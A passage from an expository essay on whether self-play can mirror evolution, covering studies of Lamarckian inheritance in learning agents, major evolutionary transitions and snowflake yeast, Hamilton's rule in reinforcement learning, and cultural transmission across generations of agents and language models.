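### Recent tests of Lamarckian inheritance

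If each generation has to learn again, a robot might do better if it inherited its parent's learned control. *Lamarckian Inheritance in Dynamic Environments* (de Bruin, Glette and Ellefsen, 2026) tested this with simulated soft robots of up to 25 blocks. Each robot had 50 attempts to learn to travel as far as possible. In the Lamarckian version, it started from its parent's best learned controllers, while in the Darwinian version it started from a slightly mutated copy of the controller its parent was born with.

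Lamarckian inheritance worked better on rough ground, however much the terrain changed between generations, because a gait that suits one rough surface usually works on another. The Darwinian robots did better on flat ground when the goal switched between left and right every generation, because the Lamarckian robots inherited expert control for the wrong direction.

The researchers then gave the robots a sensor that indicated which way to go. Lamarckian inheritance again outperformed Darwinian inheritance, and its reinforcement learning version went from the worst of the four methods to the best. Over several generations, these robots learned to use the sensor to move in either direction. The sensor did not help the Darwinian robots. Inherited learned control therefore hurt performance only when the new conditions called for different behaviour and the robot could not detect the change.

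Self-play agents can have the same problem in games like rock-paper-scissors. An agent that could recognise its opponent's style during play could keep all three replies and choose among them, much as the robots did with their sensor.

*Inherited Learning in an Artificial Ecology* (Wu, Li and Yu, 2026) simulates creatures on a grid that can rest, harvest food or divide, and that pass some of their learned preferences to their offspring. After 512 inherited updates, the population went on to fill at least 95% of the grid in all 20 runs. When the researchers erased newborns' preferences from that point on, only 6 runs reached that level. When those newborns also learned four times as fast, all 20 runs did. Inheritance and fast learning were partly interchangeable in this world, so inheriting enough could reduce the pressure to learn fast.

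Other comparisons show a smaller difference or none. In *Provably Sub-Linear Two-Timescale NeuroEvolution with Online Plasticity* (2026), networks that changed during each trial did about as well whether or not they passed the changes on. In *Neuroevolution Arena*, Ge and Cheng (2026) had populations of small networks compete on a grid. Populations that learned during life scored higher in training than those that only evolved, but the higher scores didn't determine which would win when they met. The results also depended a good deal on which training run the networks came from, and there were only three runs per condition.

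Inherited learning can even hinder a search. *A Fresh Look at Lamarckian Evolution and the Baldwin Effect* (Benito, Lutzeyer and Doerr, 2026) compares three ways of evolving solutions to mathematical puzzles. The Darwinian search scores each new candidate as it is. The other two first improve the candidate with a short local search, which stands in for learning. The Lamarckian search then keeps the improved candidate, while the Baldwinian search keeps the original but gives it the improved candidate's score.

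One of the puzzles is to pick as many points of a network as possible with no two linked. On large random networks of one kind, the Darwinian search found 30.7 points on average, the Lamarckian 37.8 and the Baldwinian 42.1. On a second puzzle, the Lamarckian and Baldwinian searches performed about equally well. The Baldwinian search kept a more varied population than the Lamarckian but took the most computing time of the three.

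Benito and colleagues then proved why discarding an improvement can help. Suppose a block of four digits must become 1111, but any other value scores higher the more zeros it has, so the search gets stuck at 0000. A mutation to 0100 moves towards the goal, but the local search turns it back into 0000. The Lamarckian search saves that 0000, so it can escape only if one mutation changes three digits at once, after which the local search supplies the fourth. The Baldwinian search gives 0100 the same score as 0000 but keeps the 1. Further mutations can then produce 0110 and 1110, and from there the local search finds 1111.

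For a string of $n$ digits in blocks of length $k$, the time each method needs grows in proportion to:

| Measure of time | Darwinian | Lamarckian | Baldwinian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds of mutation | $n^{k+1}$ | $n^k$ | $n^2$ |
| Candidates scored, if each step of local search has to score $n$ of them | $n^{k+1}$ | $n^{k+1}$ | $n^4$ |

On the second measure, which accounts for the effort spent on learning, the Baldwinian search is slower than the others for blocks of two, equal for blocks of three and faster for longer blocks. It has the advantage on problems that require several changes, none of which helps until all but one are in place. A self-play network trained by gradients is Lamarckian in this comparison, since it keeps each improvement and builds on it. StarCraft programs that abandon aircraft too early have a similar problem.

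*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which Lamarckian inheritance has a clearer advantage. After the environment changes, a population under pure selection adapts only as the few individuals that already behave well multiply, which can take arbitrarily long if they are rare enough. With inherited learning, every lineage can improve at once, so adaptation is faster if the learning is effective enough. Adaptation is faster still in a third version of the model, where individuals also create and test variants of themselves. However, if they test against the wrong target, they also approach the wrong behaviour faster.

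Inheriting weights can also preserve errors. For example, each version of KataGo inherited its predecessor's misjudgement of ring-shaped groups of stones. Retraining from new weights would probably not have removed this error, though, because separately trained Go programs shared it.

### Do agents still need to learn quickly?

In nature, each animal has to do its own learning, so selection favours brains that learn well. An animal that needs a thousand encounters with a predator to learn to avoid it won't leave many offspring. Ordinary self-play lacks this selection pressure, because a network can take millions of games to learn something and no later version has to learn it again. Training wouldn't favour a wiring rule that made learning ten times faster, because the designer chose the network's structure and the training algorithm in advance.

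The hide-and-seek agents are consistent with this account, since their long training gave them little advantage in learning new tasks. But the small number of objects and the narrow reward could explain that result just as well as the inheritance of learned weights. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would wipe an agent's weights at intervals, pass on only a small genome, and compare the result with ordinary self-play that used the same amount of computing.

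Designers can also reward learning ability without a genome. Meta-learning trains a system to learn new tasks quickly, and Zador points out that its outer loop resembles evolution. One common form looks for starting weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$\sum_i L_i\big(\theta - \alpha \nabla L_i(\theta)\big)$$

where $L_i$ measures the error on task $i$, $\nabla L_i(\theta)$ is its gradient and $\alpha$ sets the size of an update. The expression in brackets is the network's weights after one step of practice on that task. Ordinary training would minimise the error before practice, so it would look for weights that are already good at the tasks. This method looks for weights that become good quickly.

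The outer loop can still pass on every weight. The pressure to learn comes from starting each task afresh, as an animal does at birth. In another form of meta-learning, the weights stay fixed during a task and the network learns by storing past events in its memory. Language models can do something similar when they learn a new task from a few examples in a prompt. They acquired this ability by training on varied text, without a genome or births, so a genomic bottleneck can't be the only way to get it.

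Competition could also supply the varied tasks. An agent that meets a different kind of opponent in each game, without knowing which, benefits from working out the opponent's style and adjusting during play. AlphaStar's main agents were partly in this position, since their league contained hundreds of past players. An agent that always plays its latest copy benefits much less from adjusting this way. Inheriting weights whole is therefore a fairly weak objection to self-play in general, because it makes skill easier to accumulate and designers can require fast learning in other ways. It is a more serious objection to self-play in its simplest form, which doesn't require the agent to learn anything new within its "lifetime".

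## Can self-play form new, larger individuals as evolution did?

A self-play agent remains a single player with the controls its designers gave it, however much it learns. But evolution has several times combined independent units into a new, larger individual, a change biologists call a major transition. The trillions of cells in a human body descend from single-celled organisms that lived alone. Most types of human cell also contain mitochondria, energy-supplying structures descended from free-living bacteria.

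### What happens in a major transition

In 1995, the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry drew up a list of these events. They saw no theoretical reason why evolution should make organisms more complex, yet some lineages had become far more complex. They suggested that a few transitions could account for this, each of which changed how living things store and pass on information. Szathmáry (2015), in *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0*, revised the list, which includes these events:

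| Before | After | What limits conflict among the parts |
|---|---|---|
| Separate genes | Chromosomes | Linked genes get copied together |
| Separate simple cells | Complex cells with mitochondria | Mitochondria reach the next generation only through their host's offspring |
| Single cells | Animals, plants and fungi | The body usually grows from one cell, so its cells are nearly identical genetically |
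| Solitary insects | Colonies with workers that rarely or never breed | Workers help close relatives, and in some species destroy one another's eggs |
| Primate groups | Human societies with language (disputed) | Norms, reputation and punishment |

Most transitions involve four changes, which can overlap:

1. *Units form a group.* Similar units may stay together after reproducing, as the cells of an early animal did. Unlike units may also join up, as the ancestors of mitochondria did with their host.
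2. *Something suppresses conflict.* A unit that takes the benefits of the group without contributing can outbreed the others and ruin the group.
3. *The units divide the labour.* Some cyanobacteria, for example, have separate cells for photosynthesis and for capturing nitrogen, because the oxygen from photosynthesis destroys the enzyme that captures nitrogen.
4. *Selection acts on the group.* Groups differ, produce new groups that resemble them, and succeed or fail as wholes.

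Specialising increases total output when each extra bit of effort a unit puts into a task adds more than the last. Suppose a unit's output on a task is the square of the share of time it spends there. Two units that each split their time equally between two tasks produce 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 of each product. If each does one task full time, they produce 1 of each. With diminishing returns, the result can reverse. If output is the square root of the time share, the two generalists produce about 1.41 of each product, while the specialists still produce 1.

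Szathmáry describes a model of early cells that shows how selection on groups can work against selection within them. Each cell contains loose copies of several genes and needs all of them to grow. Inside a cell, the genes that copy themselves fastest crowd out the rest. But when the cell divides, its genes go to the two daughters at random, so some daughters get a better balance. Those daughters grow and divide faster, which preserves the slower genes. Joining the genes into a chromosome makes the balance much more secure, because no gene on it can be copied more often than the others.

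West, Fisher and colleagues (2015), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, use two tests for a completed transition. The members must have lost the ability to reproduce except as part of the group, and they must have so little conflict that the group acts as if it had a single goal. Human societies fail both tests. Szathmáry accepts that human groups are too short-lived to be individuals as termite colonies are. He still keeps societies with language on his list because language is a new system of inheritance and lets unrelated people negotiate who does what. Townsend, Ferraro and colleagues (2023), in *Human cooperation and evolutionary transitions in individuality*, also point to division of labour, communication and mutual dependence as features that human groups share with multicellular bodies. Much of this disagreement is about what counts as a transition, and less of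 it is about what happened.

### Why relatedness matters

A worker ant that raises its mother's young instead of its own seems to be throwing away its fitness. Hamilton's rule, named after the biologist W. D. Hamilton, explains how selection can favour this. A gene for helping can spread if

$$rB > C$$

where $C$ is the cost to the helper in offspring, $B$ is the benefit to the recipient, and $r$ is the relatedness between them. Relatedness is roughly the chance that the recipient carries a copy of the same gene through shared ancestry. For a helper choosing between its own offspring and someone else's, West and colleagues write the condition as $r_h B > r_o C$, where $r_h$ is its relatedness to the young it would help raise and $r_o$ is its relatedness to its own. In a species where both sexes have two sets of genes, this gives:

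| Whose young the helper raises | $r_h$ | $r_o$ | Extra young needed for each of its own given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those of its own clone | 1 | 1 | More than 1 |
| Its parents' (full siblings) | 1/2 | 1/2 | More than 1 |
| Its mother's, by a different father (half-siblings) | 1/4 | 1/2 | More than 2 |
| A stranger's | 0 | 1/2 | No number is enough |

In the top two rows, whatever produces the most young is best for both the helper and the group. In the third row, their interests can conflict. If helping produces 1.5 extra half-siblings for each offspring the helper gives up, the group would produce more young, but fewer copies of the helper's genes would be passed on.

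A large enough benefit would make the helper cooperate anyway, but it would still value its own young twice as much as the other young, so the conflict would return whenever the benefit was smaller. West and colleagues therefore argue that a larger benefit can't make up for low relatedness in a major transition, even though it can in Hamilton's rule.

The history of life fits this well. Species whose cells cannot live outside a body have evolved only where daughter cells stay together after dividing, so that the group is a clone. Slime moulds, by contrast, form bodies by gathering cells that may be unrelated, and only for part of their lives. Insect colonies with specialised workers seem to have evolved only in species whose females mated with one male for life or reproduced without sex. Some conflict can remain long afterwards. In *Melipona* bees, 5–14% of individuals develop as would-be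 queens, far more than the colony needs.

### What a team of agents gets for free

A designer can skip most of the long process by which evolution suppressed conflict within groups. If every member of a team receives the team's score as its reward, no member can gain at the others' expense, so the conflict never arises.

The shared reward does this work, and shared weights don't. Relatedness matters in nature because selection acts through copies of genes, but reinforcement learning acts through reward. In the hide-and-seek experiment, hiders and seekers had identical weights and were still opponents, because their rewards were opposite. Two agents with entirely different weights would have no conflict of interest if they had the same reward. (They might still cooperate badly, since a team score doesn't tell an agent whether its own actions helped.)

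But such a team isn't a new individual. The designer decides who belongs to it, usually for the length of one game. Teams don't produce other teams, and training doesn't select among them as whole units. The capture-the-flag experiment did copy winners and replace losers, but it copied single agents. If all the players share one network, one could call the network the individual and the players its parts, but that individual existed from the start, so no transition took place.

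Copying whole teams would be easy to program. It is harder to get initially independent agents to form lasting groups because they benefit from doing so, and then to have those groups replace individual agents as the competitors. A simulation in which this could happen repeatedly would have a source of new kinds of player that ordinary self-play lacks.

### The case that arms races are not enough

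Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2023) argue in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* that AI needs something like evolution's formation of larger individuals. They point out that a language model trained on a fixed collection of text can learn only what is in it. A reinforcement learning agent makes its own data by acting, but in a small, unchanging world it settles on the same actions in the same situations and stops producing new data. They want "compounding innovation", in which each discovery creates the conditions for more.

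Rivals help because their behaviour keeps changing what an agent experiences, but Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues think that arms races alone are limited. They cite the theory that games are shaped like spinning tops, with fewer distinct strategies as play improves towards the best possible. They conclude that compounding innovation seems possible only outside two-player zero-sum games. The theory supports this less strongly than they suggest, because KataGo's self-play stopped exposing its weaknesses while many remained. But self-play still failed to keep producing useful experience, so their concern is justified even if their explanation is incomplete.

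Besides arms races, agents can get new experience from crowding, which pushes them to look for unused resources, and from lasting relationships, which reward them for predicting, deceiving and learning from particular individuals. Major transitions, in which smaller units form a larger individual, go further because the larger unit can reorganise what the smaller ones experience. For example, a developing mammal's body produces more cells than it needs, and the cells compete under conditions set by the body, which keeps those that have formed suitable connections and prunes the rest.

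A larger unit could also free its members from a bad equilibrium. Suppose that each member gets 1 if all act selfishly and 3 if all cooperate, but a member that cooperates alone gets 0. No member gains by switching first, so independent learners may stay at 1 indefinitely. A larger unit that controls the signals its members receive could prompt them all to switch at once. If larger units compete with each other, selection would favour those that do this well.

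AI researchers have built partial versions of such larger individuals. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, a high-level controller chooses which of several low-level policies to run and for how long. Training both together is difficult because the controller can't learn to use policies that aren't yet competent, and the policies can't learn their roles without a competent controller. In other work, one agent adjusts the incentives of a group of selfish learners. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues say that each of their mechanisms has had only partial success alone, and propose combining them. Nobody has yet shown that the combination produces compounding innovation.

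Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that transitions would make individual agents cleverer. After a transition, the smaller units tend to become simpler. Mitochondria now depend on genes in the cell's nucleus, and specialised insect castes have smaller brains. They report that brain size also declines in social mammals as groups become more closely related and divide more of their labour. Intelligent members may be more useful to the group, but simpler ones are easier to control. Control matters because parts can pursue their own advantage, as cancer cells and egg-laying worker insects do. They therefore suspect that a transition eventually limits how much new experience its members generate, though human culture may be an exception.

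Agents that share a reward wouldn't need to be simple in order to be controlled. They might still lose abilities that their teammates supplied, as symbiotic bacteria lose genes for functions that their host performs. A transition could then make the group more capable while making its agents less capable, which is progress only if the goal was to make the group intelligent.

### Yeast that became multicellular

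Biologists have watched the early part of a transition in the laboratory. Ratcliff, Denison and colleagues (2012), in *Experimental evolution of multicellularity*, grew baker's yeast, which normally lives as single cells, and selected for cells that sank quickly through liquid. Clusters sink faster than single cells, so they soon dominated the population.

These clusters, called snowflake yeast, can appear within seven days. According to *Origins of multicellular evolvability in snowflake yeast*, they result from a single mutation that disables the gene *ACE2*, which leaves new cells attached to their mothers. As a cluster grows, its cells press against one another until a branch snaps off and becomes a new cluster. Because the cluster grows by branching, the cells in the new one all descend from the cell at its base, so they are usually clones. The yeast's geometry therefore produced high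 relatedness before the yeast had evolved any defence against cheats.

The clusters then evolved as groups, and their cells began to die at a higher rate. *Geometry Shapes Evolution of Early Multicellularity* uses a model to explain why selection could favour this. In the model, dead cells create weak points where a cluster can break, which lets the cluster produce more offspring.

In *De novo evolution of macroscopic multicellularity*, Bozdag, Zamani-Dahaj and colleagues (2023) continued selecting for size through 600 daily rounds, or about 3,000 generations. The largest yeast became visible to the naked eye. *Evolutionary consequences of nascent multicellular life cycles* reports that they were 20,000 times the size of their ancestor and 10,000 times as tough. They had evolved looser cell packing, stronger bonds between mother and daughter cells, and branches so entangled that breaking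 a cluster meant breaking many bonds. The researchers hadn't specified any of these solutions, or planned a way to feed the cells in the middle. *Metabolically driven flows enable exponential growth in macroscopic multicellular yeast* found that large clusters stir the surrounding liquid just by metabolising, which brings in more nutrients.

The researchers chose what to select for. *Oxygen suppression of macroscopic multicellularity* describes selection for sinking as a way to select directly for size, not as a copy of any natural environment. The giant clusters also remain undifferentiated, with no tissues or organs, so their cells probably don't depend on one another as an animal's cells do. This convincingly demonstrates how a group can form and start to adapt, but the result is still far from a complex body.

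Conflict can also return through cells from outside the clone. *Population density constrains coexistence of cooperative and cheating Kluyveromyces lactis* describes a related yeast in which single cells evolved to attach to snowflake clusters. These single cells sink with the clusters but grow faster than the cells that form them.

Selection for larger individuals can come from a predator rather than an experimenter. In *De novo origins of multicellularity in response to predation* (2019), Herron, Borin and colleagues exposed single-celled algae to a predator that filters its food from the water. Within about 750 generations, two of five populations had evolved multicellular structures that never appeared in populations without the predator. Competition and transitions to larger individuals are therefore compatible explanations of complexity. Conflict with an enemy can make joining together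 advantageous, although the other three populations did not become multicellular in that time.

### Groups of programs and agents with genes

Computer experiments have reproduced other parts of the process. In *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor*, self-copying programs lived in groups. A program did best within its group by performing whichever task earned the highest reward, but tournaments between groups favoured those that performed a wider range of tasks. Groups evolved to divide the labour even though some members had to perform poorly rewarded tasks. In some groups all the specialists belonged to one lineage, while in others they came from several.

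The result held when the researchers changed the time between tournaments, but even a little migration between groups greatly reduced the division of labour, as Hamilton's rule would predict, since migrants lower the relatedness within a group. Unlike a self-play team, these groups competed and reproduced as units. But the researchers had set up the groups, tasks and tournaments, so a new level of competition never had to evolve.

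Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, brought relatedness into reinforcement learning. They gave each agent a "genotype", a short list of numbers, and let $h_{ij}$ be the share of positions at which agents $i$ and $j$ match. Each agent's reward includes the others' payoffs, weighted by this similarity:

$$R_i^* = R_i + \sum_{j \neq i} h_{ij} R_j$$

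The agents then played the prisoner's dilemma, in which cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by $c$ and raises the other player's by $b$. An agent rewarded only for its own payoff should never cooperate. Under the new reward, cooperating changes an agent's total reward by $h_{ij}b - c$, so the agent should cooperate whenever $h_{ij}b > c$. This condition is Hamilton's rule with the similarity $h_{ij}$ in place of relatedness.

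In one experiment, 64 agents, one for each possible genotype of six genes with two variants each, could recognise their opponents. They learned to cooperate with opponents that were similar enough and to defect against the rest. If $b = 2$ and $c = 1$, for example, an agent should cooperate with the 21 others that match it on at least four genes. Without the weighted payoffs, everyone defected. In another experiment, agents couldn't recognise one another, but most of their links were within groups that shared a genotype. Cooperation was more common when fewer links ran between groups.

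Rosseau and colleagues present the match with Hamilton's rule as support for their method, but the rule was already built into the reward, so the match shows that the agents could learn to maximise that reward. In nature, no reward function counts a relative's offspring, and helping spreads because the relatives who receive it carry the genes for it.

The method doesn't need fixed teams. Agent A might be similar enough to B and C to help both, while B and C remain enemies. A could then mediate between them or side with one. Rosseau and colleagues propose testing this in Neural MMO, the simulated world of competing agents. Agents would also reproduce, with each parent giving a quarter of its health and resources to its offspring, and mutations would create new genotypes with their own policies. They haven't run this experiment yet. Even if it worked, it would produce relatives that help one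 another, which is only the beginning of a transition.

### Does intelligence need new levels of individuality?

Every animal with a brain is the product of at least three transitions, because its genome, its cells and its body each began as a group of smaller individuals. A brain needs billions of cells that work for the same body instead of competing to reproduce, so these early transitions were probably necessary for advanced intelligence in nature. They were not enough, since plants and fungi also went through them and have no brains. Later transitions, such as the one that produced ant colonies, seem less important, because octopuses solve difficult problems without living in groups like these.

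An engineer doesn't have to repeat the early transitions. A neural network can have billions of weights, but none of them can copy itself in a way that harms the network, and training adjusts them all for the same objective. In this sense, self-play starts with the integrated individual that evolution took billions of years to produce. Szathmáry also notes that new evolving systems can arise inside an individual, such as nervous systems and the immune systems of vertebrates. A learning agent already has a rough equivalent of a nervous system. The lack of transitions is therefore a weak reason to think that self-play can't produce intelligent agents.

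The lack of new, larger individuals in self-play is a better reason to doubt that it can go on producing new things without limit. Premise 3 of the argument requires endless room for moves and countermoves, and a new kind of individual adds moves that its parts never had. Animals, for example, evolved wings, which no single cell could do. Hide-and-seek agents can't combine into a larger body with new abilities, however long they compete. Still, transitions to new kinds of individual are rare, and most don't lead to much. Multicellularity has evolved more than 20 times, but Szathmáry counts only plants, animals and fungi as spectacular successes. Arms races between animals, such as the one between newts and snakes, have also produced new adaptations without forming a new kind of individual, so a simulation could probably produce many new things without one too.

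Transitions also complicate premise 6, that competition was the main cause of what evolved in nature. Groups may have competed with one another throughout, but they became individuals only where something had nearly stopped the competition among their members. A simulation that made every agent compete with every other would leave out this suppression of competition within groups.

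## Can generations of learning agents build up a culture?

Children are born without anything their parents learned, but they can learn much of it from their parents and other people. Social learning is learning that depends on contact with others, such as imitation or teaching. Biologists call a socially learned behaviour a tradition if it spreads through a group and persists over generations. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues mention the songs and foraging techniques of birds and whales, and the commuting routes of some fish.

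One clever animal could probably have invented most of these traditions alone. In cumulative culture, later generations build on what they learned from others until the result exceeds what any individual could discover. No one could design an aircraft from scratch in one lifetime. The psychologist Michael Tomasello compared this process to a ratchet, a wheel that turns forward but can't slip back. People have to copy accurately enough to preserve what works, occasionally improve it, and keep each improvement until someone builds on it. Other animals may be able to do this too. Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, point to birds whose routes home get more efficient over generations.

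### Why a small group might lose a skill

In 2004, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued that a group can lose skills and knowledge it has built up if it is too small. His example was Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia roughly 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the few thousand Tasmanians had a much simpler set of tools than people on the mainland. Archaeologists have found that earlier Tasmanians made bone tools and ate fish, and that later ones gave up both.

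Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, summarises Henrich's model. Everyone tries to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation. Most copies fall short, but occasionally a learner does better than the model. If $\alpha$ measures how far a typical copy falls short, and $\beta$ how much copies vary, the average skill of $N$ learners changes each generation by

$$\Delta \bar{z} = -\alpha + \beta(\ln N + 0.577)$$

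A larger group makes more attempts, so its best attempt is better. The skill improves only if $N$ is greater than $e^{\alpha/\beta - 0.577}$. That takes 84 people if $\alpha/\beta$ is 5, 616 if it is 7, and about 4,550 if it is 9. A population that shrank from 2,000 to 400 would gradually lose a skill with a ratio of 7 but keep one with a ratio of 5.

The anthropologist Dwight Read replied in 2006 that the complexity of hunter-gatherers' tools depends more on environmental risk than on population size. The Tasmanians may have stopped fishing because other food was easier to get. Ten years later, the philosopher Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued that models like Henrich's link population size to complexity only under implausible conditions. One problem is the assumption that everyone copies the best performer. If children learn mostly from their parents, they gain little from a brilliant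 toolmaker in another family. Henrich's model shows how group size could affect the complexity of tools, but Tasmania is weak evidence that it did.

### Cultural memory as a way out of cycles

Leibo and colleagues propose that an exceptionally long cultural memory keeps human competition from cycling through the same tactics. Suppose one army wins with cavalry, its rival answers with pikes, and archers then defeat the pikemen. If everyone has forgotten how to fight cavalry, cavalry will work again. If people remember, a tactic has to beat the old defences as well as the latest one, which gives armies a reason to invent new tactics.

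Leibo and colleagues describe a loop that could keep this going. A growing population competes for limited resources, which motivates innovation. Social learning spreads useful innovations, which lets the population grow further. A larger population is also less likely to lose a skill by chance, such as when the only person who has it dies. The loop runs until the environment can't support more people.

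They add a second loop, in which groups punish aggressive members and people evolve to be more tolerant. Tolerance makes communication easier, and better communication makes it easier to enforce the group's rules.

Remembering old opponents has a similar effect in self-play, but it leads to something new only if the game has a better strategy to find, which ordinary rock-paper-scissors doesn't. Forgetting isn't always harmful. Leibo and colleagues note that the Go program AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several standard human opening patterns and later abandoned some of them for better ones.

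They did not test the proposal in an experiment, and they list building such a loop in a simulation as an open question. Researchers have since built parts of the ratchet, but mostly in tasks where no rival improves in response.

### What passes between agents in training

Four things in AI training look somewhat like culture:

| What the newcomer gets | Who or what selects from it | Can it combine several sources? |
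|---|---|---|
| Its predecessor's weights | Nobody, so errors come too | Not usually, since it has one predecessor |
| A pool of past opponents | The rule that chooses its opponents | Only indirectly, by learning to beat many of them |
| A teacher's outputs to match (distillation) | The designer, who chooses the teacher | Yes, if there are several teachers |
| A view of other agents acting | The learner | Yes, if it can watch several agents |

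A pool of opponents preserves old strategies, but the learner only has to beat those strategies and may never learn to use them. In distillation, a student network trains to reproduce a teacher's outputs. The student needs access to the teacher's policy, and its training rewards it for matching whatever the teacher does, including mistakes.

Learning by watching another agent is closer to human social learning. The learner's reward comes only from the task, so it imitates only as much as imitation helps. It could copy the first half of one agent's route and the second half of another's, then try a shortcut that neither had found.

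### Learning by watching

In *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022; journal version 2023), Bhoopchand and colleagues at DeepMind trained an agent to learn by imitating an expert. The agent has to visit a set of goals in a simulated three-dimensional world without knowing the right order. The expert knows the order but is only present for some of the training, so the agent benefits from following it and remembering the route.

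After training, the agent's weights stayed fixed, but it could still follow an expert in an unfamiliar world and then repeat the route alone by storing what it saw in its memory. DeepMind's overview *Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments* (2022) reports that the agent could learn a new behaviour from one human demonstration, though it had never trained on human data. The agent copied accurately, but the knowledge passed only once, from an expert to a student.

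Cook and colleagues added successive generations of agents and used three tasks. In the first, an agent has to learn a sequence of up to 24 digits by guessing, and gains or loses a point for each guess. In the second, it has to find the right order to visit goals on a grid. In the third, it has to find a short route through a set of cities when it can't see where some or all of them are.

Each generation starts from random weights and trains in a world where it can see members of the previous generation act. They are always visible at first, but the chance of seeing them falls steadily to zero, so the new agents have to manage alone by the end. The new agents are not rewarded for imitation.

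For the digits, two generations were enough to outperform a single agent that trained for as long as five generations combined. On the grid, the generations outperformed an agent that trained continuously for the same total time. With 24 cities, it again took two generations to outperform a single agent trained for as long as five, and later generations improved little.

So later generations can exceed what one agent learns in the same total training time, partly because the single agent got stuck. Neural networks tend to overcommit to what they learn early, and a new generation starts without those habits. Resetting part of a single agent's network also helped, though combining resets with generations worked better than either alone. The comparison may favour the generations somewhat, because in the digit and city tasks each had five or more members learning in parallel, while the lone agent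 had nobody to watch. The tasks are also small, since a perfect score on the first requires knowing just 24 digits.

Cook and colleagues also ran a faster version, in which each generation lasts one episode and agents learn through their memory while their weights stay fixed. The researchers first trained the agents alongside a guide that knew the answer but sometimes made mistakes. Over several generations on new digit sequences, the agents did better than the guide. Results were worse when the guide made too few mistakes during training, apparently because the agents learned to rely on it and stopped exploring. When it made too many, they learned that watching it was useless.

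How well a group innovates also depends on who shares with whom. In SAPIENS (2022), Nisioti and colleagues had groups of reinforcement learners share stored experiences while they looked for ways to combine elements into new ones. They compared fully connected groups with other networks, including some whose connections changed over time. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues cite this work as evidence that agents are best at building on earlier innovations when their connections change. If everyone shares everything all the time, a group can settle on the first decent idea. Sharing helped less when the task had one obvious path. *TerraLingua* (2026) cites a similar result, that groups of language models innovate most when only some members are connected.

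### Traditions among language models

Language models can pass on knowledge in words, so experiments with successive generations of them are easy to set up. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which agents could give resources to one another. After each of ten generations, the more successful half survived and advised newcomers, who wrote their own strategies. Cooperation increased among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, didn't reliably increase with Gemini 1.5, and fell with GPT-4o. Vallinder and Hughes couldn't rule out that the newcomers' rewriting shifted strategies in one direction regardless of which agents survived, so the experiment doesn't establish that selection caused the change.

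*GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026) looked at whether agents could pass on an invention. In each pair, one agent could see a sick alien and the other had the instructions for treating it. Every character they sent used up time. When time was short and they could discuss their results between rounds, pairs of strong models invented compact codes. One pair used "@L12gA" for an instruction that takes a long sentence in English.

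After 14 rounds, the researchers replaced one agent with a newcomer. It could see up to ten earlier rounds of messages and actions, but not the discussions in which the pair had agreed on the code. Newcomers did better the more rounds they had seen. Some codes passed on much more easily than others:

| Model | Original pair's success rate | Success rate with a newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 84.8% | 97.0% |
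| Opus 4.7 | 93.9% | 54.5% |

Llama 3.3 70B, a weaker model, never invented a code in these tests, but it could partly learn codes that Sonnet 4.6 had invented. A tradition can therefore give an agent an ability it couldn't have developed alone. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues conclude that language models have the ingredients for cumulative culture. However, they replaced an agent only once and did not test whether newcomers would improve the code.

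*The Ratchet Effect in Silico* (Zhuang, 2025) describes four small language models that solve mathematics problems and check one another's solutions. If all the other models approve a solution, it can enter a shared memory, which the models later train on. Their average score on four tests rose from 41.5 to 54.8. Removing the checking lowered the final score much more than removing the shared memory did. Without checking, the models ended at 37.8, below their starting score, and without the shared memory they ended at 49.6.

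*Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2026) trained groups of four agents for up to six generations. Each generation learned from whichever of the previous generation's outputs passed an automatic check. In one task, the agents held different facts and had to pool them to answer a question. The group's accuracy rose from 51% to 89% over five generations, far above the accuracy of agents that trained only on their solo work.

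In Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can't see their own cards, the score rose from 0 to about 4.5 out of 25. He and colleagues compared groups that learned from their immediate predecessors with groups that kept training on games from one fixed generation. By the third generation, the first scored 4.1 and the second 2.9, so learning from a predecessor that had itself improved helped.

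But the gains shrank quickly. On planning problems the groups hadn't seen, the four generations improved on their predecessors by 29.5, 8.0, 2.4 and 2.1 percentage points. He et al. conclude that a group needs new problems that it can solve only some of the time. These groups had no rivals, but a rival that kept improving might supply such problems.

### Eight agents or eight lives

Cook and colleagues found that generations of agents could outperform a single agent with one long life. Liu (2026) found the opposite with language models in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*. Liu built 56 small worlds with hidden rules. In one, for example, an agent might have to work out which actions on two dials and two buttons light a row of lamps. In one condition, a single agent played eight lives and remembered everything. In the other, eight agents played one life each, and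 each left its successor a note of at most 300 characters. That was long enough, since the designers' notes stated all the rules within this limit and nearly always led to success.

All six models learned less in the chain than as a single agent. For four of them, the eighth agent in the chain did about as well as the single agent in its fourth life. For the other two, it matched the single agent in its second or third life.

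Liu then changed one part of the process at a time. These are the average scores out of 5 for GPT-6.1 Sol on the ten worlds where the chain lost most:

| Arrangement | Average score in lives 5–8 |
|---|---|
| Each note written from the last note and one life | 1.65 |
| Each note written from the full record of all earlier lives | 3.47 |
| No notes, with each new agent reading the full record | 4.29 |
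| One agent with eight lives | 4.24 |

A new agent given the full record did as well as the agent that had been there from the start, so replacing the agent did no harm. Shortening the record to 300 characters lowered performance, but most of the loss came from writing summaries of summaries. Asking for evidence or a more structured note barely helped.

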